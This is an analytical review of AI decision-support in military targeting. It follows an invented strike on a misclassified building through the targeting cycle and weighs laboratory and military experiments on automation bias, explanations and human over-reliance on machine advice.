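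### Targeting, from nomination to assessment

Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that an AI-DSS can do harm even when a person still makes the decision. They study the reported use of such systems by the Israel Defense Forces since October 2023, and argue that software increasingly helps identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude people's involvement in legally important decisions. Reports from a war cannot establish what each officer saw or checked, but following a single target through the cycle shows how the constraint could work.

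In this invented case, men unload crates from trucks at night outside a three-storey building. Software classes the building as an ammunition store. Eight families, about forty people, have recently moved into the upper floors.

Nomination means putting a candidate forward for the target list. Software can do this by looking for places or people whose data resemble those of known targets, and it can rank the results. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the ranking influences which potential targets users see and focus on. Here the building ranks third out of sixty, and the staff have time to examine only twenty, so they never look at the other forty. They could not review everything by hand. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would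 need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

An enemy who learns how the automated ranking of targets works can fill the top of the list with decoys. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence journal, describes Chinese army exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons. The attacking side reportedly lost about half its force. The public accounts give few details and do not isolate the effect of automated ranking, but the tactic would work on any staff that examined only the top of a list.

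Identification means establishing what a possible target is. Maven puts a yellow box around the candidate in satellite or drone video, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. CSIS describes this validation as quick and straightforward, but speed helps only if the analyst can see a mistake in the picture. For example, an analyst who reads "ammunition store" might look for crates, find them and agree. Without the label, the same analyst might have asked what the building was used for and noticed washing on the roof, which suggests that people live there.

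The staff then estimate collateral damage, meaning the harm an attack would do to civilians and their property. Software can combine a weapon's blast radius with the number of people expected in that kind of building at that hour. At three in the morning, that number might be two for an ammunition store and forty for a block of flats. People have to judge whether the number fits this particular building. They also have to judge whether the attack meets the legal duties of precaution and proportionality, because no estimate can settle that.

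Another tool could help the staff at this point. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application used by the US Air Force, with optional AI that searches unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target. There is too much of this data for people to read during a targeting cycle, and it could include a message about families moving in. The company's demonstration for the magazine showed that the tool can make such a search, but not how often it finds what matters. A search that finds nothing may also reassure people more than it should, because families without telephones leave few traces.

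The choice of weapon depends on the casualty estimate. With two expected casualties a large bomb looks acceptable, but with forty the staff would have looked for a smaller bomb or a different hour, or dropped the target. Maven can already propose and rank the aircraft or guns available for a strike, and in public demonstrations users compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The ranking shows which could strike soonest, but it does not solve the weaponeering problem of which weapon will do what the commander wants with the least harm. Language models have not looked like a safe way to solve it either. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, and one press report they cite has the word "worthless" in its headline.

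Approval comes in the fourth of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's six targeting phases. By then the staff have a label for the target, an estimate of civilian deaths and a weapon. These are consistent with each other, but the estimate and the weapon were both based on the label, so their agreement is no evidence that the label is right. The low estimate may also affect who decides, because some forces have required more senior approval once expected civilian deaths pass a set number. A strike with two expected deaths might stay with a more junior officer, who can approve it, refuse it or send the file back, though sending it back takes time.

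*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, proposes a coordinating program that would split a request among specialised agents. A human would have to approve every recommendation that could affect weapons, and each of these recommendations would have to include a justification that an officer can trace to its sources. The justification probably does more good than the approval step, because an officer who could see that the label "ammunition store" rested on one night of video would have a reason to ask for another. However, tracing the sources would not reveal a report that no agent had opened.

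The officer also needs to know what counts as an adequate check. An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical commander who has to improvise the procedure and happens to choose well, though the next commander may not.

After a strike, software can compare before-and-after images and draft the damage report. If a building full of families was mistaken for an ammunition store and analysts check only whether it is still standing, they will record a success. The next round of targeting will then use that building as a confirmed example of what an ammunition store looks like.

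A false output from an AI-DSS does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, as Blanchard and Bruun point out. This partly supports the common belief, which Dorsey (2025) describes in *Proportionality under Pressure*, that errors in an AI-DSS are not critical because people can correct them. In the example, the staff had at least four chances to stop the strike, but each was less useful than the one before unless somebody brought in information that did not depend on the first label. Adding a fifth reviewer who sees the same file would help very little.

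Software can also show planners more options, or bring up a report that nobody had time to find. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts once spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If analysts spent even part of the time saved by software looking for reasons not to strike, targeting could become more careful.

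### Which decisions can go further

The table compares the three jobs as they usually are. Each has exceptions.

| | Ammunition resupply | Air tasking | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo an error? | Usually, by sending another truck, at a cost of hours | Yes until the aircraft fly, though late changes disturb other missions | Not after the weapon lands |
| How much time is there? | Hours to about three days | About three days, with fixed deadlines | A day or more for planned targets, sometimes minutes for others |
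| How easy is a check? | Easy on the spot, since someone can count shells; harder from headquarters | Easy for fuel, timing and crews if the records are right; hard for priorities | Often hard; the truth about a building may stay unknown even after the strike |
| Who answers for the result? | The commander who approves the order, and units for their own reports | The air component commander, who runs the cycle | The commander who approves the strike |

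A headquarters can safely give software a larger part in a decision when people can undo the result, have time to review it and can check it easily. Routine resupply meets all three conditions if the stock counts are accurate. Software could issue some orders on its own unless an officer vetoed them, such as an order to restock an artillery battery to its normal level by an open road when no other unit would lose its share. The commander would be accountable for setting those limits. If two units want the same shells, or the road is under fire, a person should decide, because a mistake can lead to the loss of a battery or a convoy.

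In air tasking, software can do most of the scheduling and document drafting, with a second program checking every draft against fuel, timing and crew records. People should still set the value of each target and approve any late change that takes a tanker or an escort from another mission. Weaponeering for standard targets is a borderline case. A headquarters could let software propose the weapons load and compare its proposals with those of experienced planners for some months before relying on it.

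Very little of the final judgement in targeting passes the test, but much of the work around it does, including gathering images, comparing every target with the current no-strike list and searching for signs of civilians. Software could also be allowed to put a strike on hold, though not to start one, because an officer can lift a mistaken hold, usually after only some delay, but cannot undo a mistaken strike. The exception is when the target is a launcher about to fire, since a delay of a few minutes may let it kill people.

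Commanders feel the strongest pressure to delegate when a target is about to disappear, but the table gives the least support for delegating those decisions. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it selects targets and fires by itself. Armed forces accept the automatic mode, even though a strike on the wrong aircraft cannot be undone, because the incoming missile may arrive while the system waits for a person. In that mode, the human decision comes earlier, when an officer chooses the mode and decides which aircraft are allowed in that part of the sky.

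## Laboratory studies of complacency and automation bias

The ideas of complacency and automation bias in current writing on military AI come largely from laboratory experiments in which researchers deliberately made a machine err and counted how many errors people caught. Many of these experiments had students operate simulated aircraft controls.

### Monitoring a machine that seldom changes

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten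 minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

The constant group in the 1993 experiment included people whose automated routine was steadily poor as well as people whose routine was steadily good, so a lack of change seems to have dulled their attention. This differs slightly from the reliability paradox that writers on automation often describe, in which people get worse at catching a machine's failures as the machine gets better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly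 accurate automation than with automation that varied between high and low accuracy. The paper takes this to suggest that higher accuracy increases automation bias, but the comparison changes both the average accuracy and how steady it is. Rare failures probably are harder to catch, given what Bainbridge reported about vigilance, though this comparison cannot show how much harder.

Even if the paradox holds in full, it does not make an accurate system worse than an inaccurate one. Suppose an old system gets 100 of 1,000 target nominations wrong and the staff catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. A new system gets only 10 wrong, and the staff, who now rarely see a mistake, catch 2. The share they catch has fallen from 80 to 20 percent, but only 8 wrong nominations get through. Even if the staff caught none, 10 would get through, half as many as with the old system.

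The danger comes on the day the new system stops being accurate. If an enemy sets out decoys and the system gets 100 nominations wrong, a staff that still catches one in five will approve 80 of them. With the old system and the old habits, the same number of mistakes would have led to 20 wrong approvals. (The figures are invented, and a real staff might notice after the first few.)

### Errors of omission and commission

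*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a decision aid. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and displayed what to press.

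Each student faced 100 events in about 67 minutes. The aid did not announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The unaided score for the third row was calculated by subtraction from the other figures.

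| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid made both kinds of error. On average, they missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.2 of the same events. They also followed, on average, 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at a gauge would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

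Yet the students with the aid did better overall. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, students without the aid outperformed those with it, but in the NASA figures this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. If they had relied on it to the same extent however often it failed, it would have stopped helping once it failed on roughly one event in five.

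That sum weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on one of the 12 failure events mattered about twice as much as a mistake on any other event, the aid would have done more harm than good. In targeting, following a wrong instruction may mean attacking civilians, so such a mistake could easily matter more than twice as much.

The students made these errors even though they thought the aid less reliable than it was. It was right 94 percent of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions, and they estimated about 82 percent for each. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map points tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). They answered the questionnaire after the session, however, so some may have been explaining to themselves what they had just done.

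The scores also don't show whether students failed to look at the gauges or looked and believed the aid anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence they could easily check, and strong automation bias, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. In a headquarters, a display that puts the second image beside the label would help an analyst who never opened that image, but not one who had seen it and accepted the label anyway.

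Skitka also tested whether a second person helps. In an experiment with 144 students working alone or in pairs, crews followed an average of 3.3 of six wrong instructions and missed an average of 1.9 of six unannounced events. Pairs did no better than individuals. Reminders to verify did not help either, though a warning about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions followed. The second student in each pair was also doing multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so the result for pairs applies better to a busy colleague at the next desk than to an officer whose only job is to check.

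### Why wrong advice does more harm than wrong information

An experiment on the Tomahawk cruise missile involved a task closer to military command. The US Navy was developing a version that operators could redirect in flight, with up to 128 missiles in a single strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain examined whether software should recommend which missile to send when a new target appeared.

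Sixty-four engineering students received about an hour and a half of training and then a printed grid of missiles and targets. The grid showed which missiles could reach a new target and how much time remained to decide. Each student solved one problem with the grid alone and one with added symbols that ranked the three candidate missiles. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the algorithm could not take a piece of intelligence into account.

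Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. They chose correctly less often when the ranking was wrong than when it was right, and they took no longer to decide, so the conflict with the intelligence does not seem to have slowed them down. The students with the wrong ranking also had an extra fact to weigh, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy. Each student made one decision per condition, and Cummings and Guerlain said that the result did not establish cause and effect.

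Cummings and Guerlain nevertheless dropped the ranking from their next prototype. Software would still find every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, which is tedious work with clear rules, but the operator would compare them unaided. In Maven's public demonstrations, users rank aircraft and guns in much the way that Cummings and Guerlain decided to avoid.

Cummings and Guerlain also cite an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder with pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice did better than pilots given none, and those given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the state of the aircraft without recommending what to do.

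Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman compared the two kinds of aid in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007). Eighteen participants made targeting decisions in a "sensor to shooter" simulation. One version of the software organised the information they needed, and three others offered decisions in different forms. When the software was right, people decided faster than they did by hand. At the higher of two reliability levels, its mistakes reduced accuracy more when it recommended a decision than when it only presented information. Automating information is therefore safer than automating decisions, but at the lower reliability level, mistakes by either kind of aid reduced accuracy.

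A busy person can accept a recommendation without forming any view of the problem, whereas someone given only the information must work out what to do and may notice in doing so that something does not fit.

A 2014 meta-analysis looked for the same pattern in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked each experiment's systems from least to most automated and calculated how closely the ranking matched the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if performance improves with every step up in automation, −1 if it worsens with every step, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

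The average was 0.51 for routine work, with the automation functioning, and −0.34 for performance after the automation had broken down and people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of what was happening also fell as automation increased, with an average of −0.29. The National Academies call this trade-off the lumberjack effect. The evidence for the harm after a breakdown is weaker than the evidence for the routine benefit, because only nine of the experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown, and their results ranged from no effect to a complete reversal of the routine benefit.

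The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In a targeting cell, that is roughly the difference between a map of detected vehicles and a ranked list of vehicles to strike. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis selected its studies reasonably, but they doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. They regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones, with behaviour that cannot be predicted from their parts. If they are right, a headquarters would have to measure the size of the problem on its own systems.

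### Workload and the difficulty of checking

Giving reviewers fewer tasks may not be enough to prevent over-reliance, even though complacency disappeared in the 1993 experiment when people had nothing else to do. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe earlier reviews that found automation bias in people who had only one task. In those reviews, the bias depended on mental load, and especially on how difficult it was to verify the machine's output.

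The two findings are compatible. A person with only one task can check a machine at a glance if that means reading a gauge, but may still accept the machine's answer without checking it if that means rereading forty intelligence reports. Relieving an analyst of radio and telephone duties would help the analyst check labels on clear images, but would help much less with checking a judgement about what a building is for.

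An aid may not reduce workload much. Students in Skitka's study found the work equally difficult with and without the aid, and those who had it steered no better. They could have used any attention it saved to steer more accurately or to look at the gauges.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions with software that could do part of the work. Participants used the software significantly more under time pressure, but the researchers found no significant change in problem-solving strategy. More frequent use alone is not evidence of over-reliance, because it is sensible to use good software more when time is short.

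### Machines that explain themselves

The aids in these experiments displayed a symbol or a short instruction. Current systems can also give reasons, which designers have hoped would help people spot bad advice.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often do not improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Very technical or very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced people who know little about AI. Making people put more effort into verification reduced complacency. The review left out preprints and conference papers, where much of the research on language models first appears, so its findings apply more to older forms of AI.

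Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested explanations on people playing a strategy game and people doing a mock radiology task. The explanations did not reduce automation bias, and in some cases they increased it. They also shortened the work and often made people more accurate. A headquarters that measured only speed and overall accuracy could therefore adopt explanations without noticing that its staff were no better at rejecting bad advice.

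Experiments with language models have produced similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on the models' answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length made the answers no more accurate.

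Commission errors therefore also occur with fluent systems, and may become more common because wrong answers now come with supporting arguments. The finding about sources is more encouraging, because a source gives the reader something to check that the model did not write, though the reader still has to open it.

Omission errors probably carry over to military command as well, and are harder to prevent there. Skitka's students could have found every unannounced event by looking at their screens. An officer who reads a machine-written summary cannot see what it leaves out, and it would be unfair to call that officer complacent unless there was time to read the original reports.

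It is less certain that changing reliability keeps people alert. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people could detect the malfunctions for themselves. Language models are good at some tasks and poor at others, which should likewise keep users watchful if they notice the errors. But a false paragraph can read exactly like a true one, and a user who never discovers the bad answers will experience the model as constantly reliable.

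Language models also make it harder to separate information from advice. An intelligence summary looks like information, but it already reflects choices about which reports matter and how they fit together. In the older experiments, people who had only an information aid could generally still see the underlying data. A headquarters that uses a language model only for summaries may therefore still face the greater risks associated with automated advice.

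### What changes outside the laboratory

Professionals make these errors too, so the use of students matters less than one might expect. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Neither result shows how often an intelligence analyst would err, and Kahn and colleagues point out that there is still little behavioural research on military users.

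Students in these experiments faced no consequences for pressing the wrong button. An officer approving a strike has much stronger reasons to double-check, which should make officers more careful than the students were. But an officer may also have other strikes to review and a superior waiting, which should make them less careful. These experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

Experimenters also make machines fail often, because they have only an hour or two to observe the result. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, and half of the Tomahawk students received bad advice the only time they received any. A targeting system that makes one serious mistake a month gives its users far less practice in spotting mistakes, so experiments may make people look more alert than they would be with such a system. Participants also lack the months that staff officers have to learn that a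 particular tool is poor in fog or confuses tractors with launchers.

The gauges may be the most artificial part of the design. Students knew that the gauges were always right, so anyone who followed the aid when a gauge contradicted it was clearly wrong. A headquarters has no source that it knows is always right. When the software labels a building an ammunition store and an informant reports that families live there, either could be wrong, and the informant could be working for the enemy. An officer who sides with the software might be showing automation bias or might have good reason to distrust the informant, and an observer with the same file could not always tell which.

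## Experiments with cadets, soldiers and officers

Few experiments have tested how military personnel respond to AI advice. Those experiments did not find the general deference to machines that many writers on the law and ethics of military AI expect. American cadets followed some wrong advice, but less of it than civilians did. Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers. Australian trainee officers made about equally good decisions when the labels on their screens were right, wrong or missing. However, all of these tests were short, and in two of them the machine was wrong as often as it was right.

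### Aircraft identification at West Point

The American experiment reused a test designed for the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each.

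After most answers, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. Participants read on screen either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing was still going on. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

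| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which the person switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of the trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted share of trials in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The two sets of percentages have different denominators. Each cadet judged five easier aircraft, and AI advice was expected in four in nine of these judgements, or about 524 trials. The 516 in the table therefore seem to be all the easier trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. The adjusted figures cover only the trials with wrong advice, 870 across both groups, and allow for differences in age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. For the cadets, 20 errors in half of 516 trials is 7.8 percent,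 close to the adjusted figure.

The higher figures are more useful to a commander because they measure how often people follow the machine when it is wrong. Cadets did so about one time in twelve, and the public nearly one time in five. Because there were so few errors to count, the cadets' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

Even these figures include some trials that could not have produced this kind of error. If a participant had already misidentified the aircraft and the AI gave the same wrong answer, the participant had no correct answer to abandon. The cadets were probably right at the first attempt more often than the public, so they had more correct answers to lose. Excluding the trials in which participants were already wrong would probably make the cadets look even better.

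But the gap may also have arisen because the cadets were better at the task. The public scored 52 percent on the practice aircraft, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The cadets could tell the aircraft apart and needed less help. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups, although five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

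### Were the cadets averse to the algorithm?

Kahn and colleagues also report that both the cadets and the public rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The researchers classify 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's as algorithm aversion. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

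These rates almost certainly include people who were already right. The AI gave the right answer in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and 229 trials counted as aversion. If the cadets had started with a wrong answer in all 229, they would have initially misidentified nearly nine in ten of the aircraft the AI got right, after getting 77 percent right in practice. In most of the 229 trials, the cadets must have identified the aircraft correctly, seen that the AI agreed and kept their answer.

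If the cadets did about as well in these rounds as in practice, they had a mistake to correct in only about 60 of the 258 trials. Subtracting 229 from 258 suggests that they corrected around 30 of those mistakes. That remainder is small and could be off by ten or more, so it can't support a firm estimate of aversion. But it shows that two groups with nearly identical published rates could have differed a good deal in how they treated useful advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

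The cadets did respond to how the screen described the adviser, switching in 8.5 percent of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when testing was described as still under way. The comparison group made almost no distinction. (These rates come from the paper's text, which reports about half as much switching overall as its tables do.) Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given the information on the screen, but it could not have improved their scores, because the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one.

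Cadets also switched about as often on the advice of a human analyst (6.1 percent of trials) as on that of an AI (6.5 percent). Some of what the experiment counts as automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice. The error analysis covers only advice from the AI, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice from a human analyst would have misled the cadets as often.

### Training, dates and knowledge of AI

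Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. All cadets study military technology, decision-making and the basics of AI. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the evidence, since the experiment had no untrained cadets for comparison. Horowitz told the magazine that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

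The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 people their course director emailed, and they earned a few extra course points for taking part. Seventy-two percent were men, against 43 percent of the comparison group, and more of them were studying science or engineering. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries.

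The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason is persuasive for the aircraft task, but the second is weaker for university students, many of whom had by 2025 noticed a chatbot presenting an error as fact. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the three years between the tests. Testing a new sample of students would settle the matter at fairly low cost.

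Participants who knew more about AI did not make significantly fewer errors, which suggests that knowledge of AI was not what protected the cadets. None of AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age or sex predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. Something else about the cadets may have mattered more, such as how seriously they took a military task.

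The main evidence that knowledge of AI does matter comes from the 9,000-person survey. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI from familiarity, experience and two quiz questions, then estimated how likely people were to switch answers after advice from an AI. The probability was 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their reading, complete novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and people with more knowledge judge it about right.

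The curve does not show that directly, because it counts every switch, whether the participant corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. The fall in the switching rate from 25 to 16 percent could mean that knowledgeable people made fewer errors, missed more corrections, or both. The sample also included very few experts, with only 25 of 9,016 participants answering both quiz questions correctly.

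A less prominent result in the same paper supports the theory better. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches that corrected a mistake with switches that spoiled a right answer. Corrections made up about half of these switches among people with the least AI background and nearly 70 percent among those with the most. This measure is closer to calibrated reliance because it reflects which advice people followed, not just how much. However, the study did not assign participants to learn about AI, so the difference may have another cause. For example, people who read up on technology may also look more carefully at pictures of aircraft.

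### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky asked military personnel whether to approve a strike, a graver decision than identifying an aircraft. They recreated the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the basic comparison, in which participants assessed intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts.

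*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when people, rather than software, had supplied the intelligence. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants had more detailed information about the target. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

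This is by far the largest of the military experiments, and its task is the closest to the decision that worries critics of AI targeting. It is good evidence against the idea that officers approve proposals simply because they come from a computer. But it compares two sources of intelligence, so it measures trust in software relative to trust in people. Suppose a careful reviewer should refuse all of 100 proposed strikes. If participants approve 50 when the proposals come from officers and 40 when they come from software, they trust the software less but still approve 40 strikes they should have refused.

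Calling this reluctance aversion is also debatable. Rejecting a machine's advice is a mistake only if the machine's record justifies following it, and a lower approval rate does not measure that record. A reviewer can ask a human analyst how certain an identification is and who else has looked at it, but cannot question software that shows only a conclusion. Demanding more from such software may be good judgement when many civilians could die.

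This would also help explain the effect of the additional information. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. A reader's comment below it says that the scenarios in the second experiment included three pieces of source data. Participants who could see what a recommendation was based on had less reason to care who or what had compiled it.

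That is a clear gain if the target is sound, since the force no longer passes over a good recommendation merely because software produced it. But the same explanation could do harm if the target is a mistake. For the building wrongly classed as an ammunition store, the software could truthfully cite video of crates, a record of trucks arriving at night and a resemblance to known stores. All three would make a strike look better justified, and none would show that there were families upstairs. In the laboratory, Vered and colleagues found that explanations did not help people resist bad advice and sometimes made them more likely to follow it.

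An experiment can test whether explanations improve strike decisions only if it includes some strikes that should go ahead and some that should not. A good explanation would raise approval of the sound strikes and lower approval of the others. A display could close the gap between human and machine sources while raising approval of every strike, so closing that gap does not show that decisions have improved.

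According to the same reader's comment, men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, approval depended on the participant as well as on the source of the intelligence.

Participants also knew that nobody would die because of their answers and that researchers would read them. Another reader contrasted the findings with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. A quick approval is not necessarily wrong, but people in a study may well take more care than people with a queue of targets. Shereshevsky himself calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

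### Australian trainee officers and labels on a screen

An experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy tested decisions to fire. Two publications describe it: a full report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, and a shorter article by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*

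Eighty-one trainee officers each played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission by remotely controlling a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip a stranger appeared and eventually produced a rifle, another gun, a camera or a phone. Participants could click a mouse to shoot, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Text imitating object-recognition software labelled the scene correctly in about a third of the clips and incorrectly in another third. The remaining clips had no labels.

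In the first round, with 54 participants, the labels made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels. They darkened and blurred it and tested another 27 people, but the labels again made no significant difference. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
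| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |

(The full report gives these as results for the rifle and camera clips alone, but they average out to its overall rates of 77.6 and 69.4 percent, so they seem to cover all the clips.)

With blurred footage, people decided correctly slightly more often with wrong labels (72.2 percent) than with correct ones (69.4 percent), almost certainly by chance. Twenty-seven people each watched 12 clips, which makes 324 decisions, or about 108 for each kind of label, so the difference amounts to three decisions. Across both rounds, participants decided correctly about 76 percent of the time with correct labels and 75 percent with wrong ones, and the margin of error on that difference is roughly seven percentage points either way.

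The Australian result therefore conflicts less with the American one than it seems to. Wrong advice misled the West Point cadets about 8 percent of the time. The Australian experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size, particularly as the researchers analysed the clips in four smaller groups. It rules out a large influence of labels in clips like these, but not a smaller one that would matter over thousands of decisions.

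Participants made far more mistakes on their own than the labels caused. Using their model, the researchers estimated that participants decided correctly 94 percent of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle and the footage was clear, but 32 percent of the time when the same person held a camera. They would therefore have shot about two in three of the people with cameras, and four in five when the footage was blurred. The researchers think the camera's unusual shape caused these mistakes.

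Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the participants as hesitant to fire. They cite an accuracy in the clear clips of 96.1 percent for withholding fire and 68.9 percent for shooting. These figures fit the other results only if they are the shares of each type of decision that were correct. On that reading, participants who held their fire were nearly always right, but almost a third of the shots hit someone who was no threat, which suggests that participants were ready to shoot.

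A correct label would have been most valuable when the stranger held a camera. The published models estimate one average effect of labels for both objects in each set of clips, so the results for rifles, which participants already recognised nearly every time, could have masked a benefit for cameras. Participants also remained very confident, even when they were wrong, which gave them little reason to read the labels. Their confidence was higher with blurred footage than with clear.

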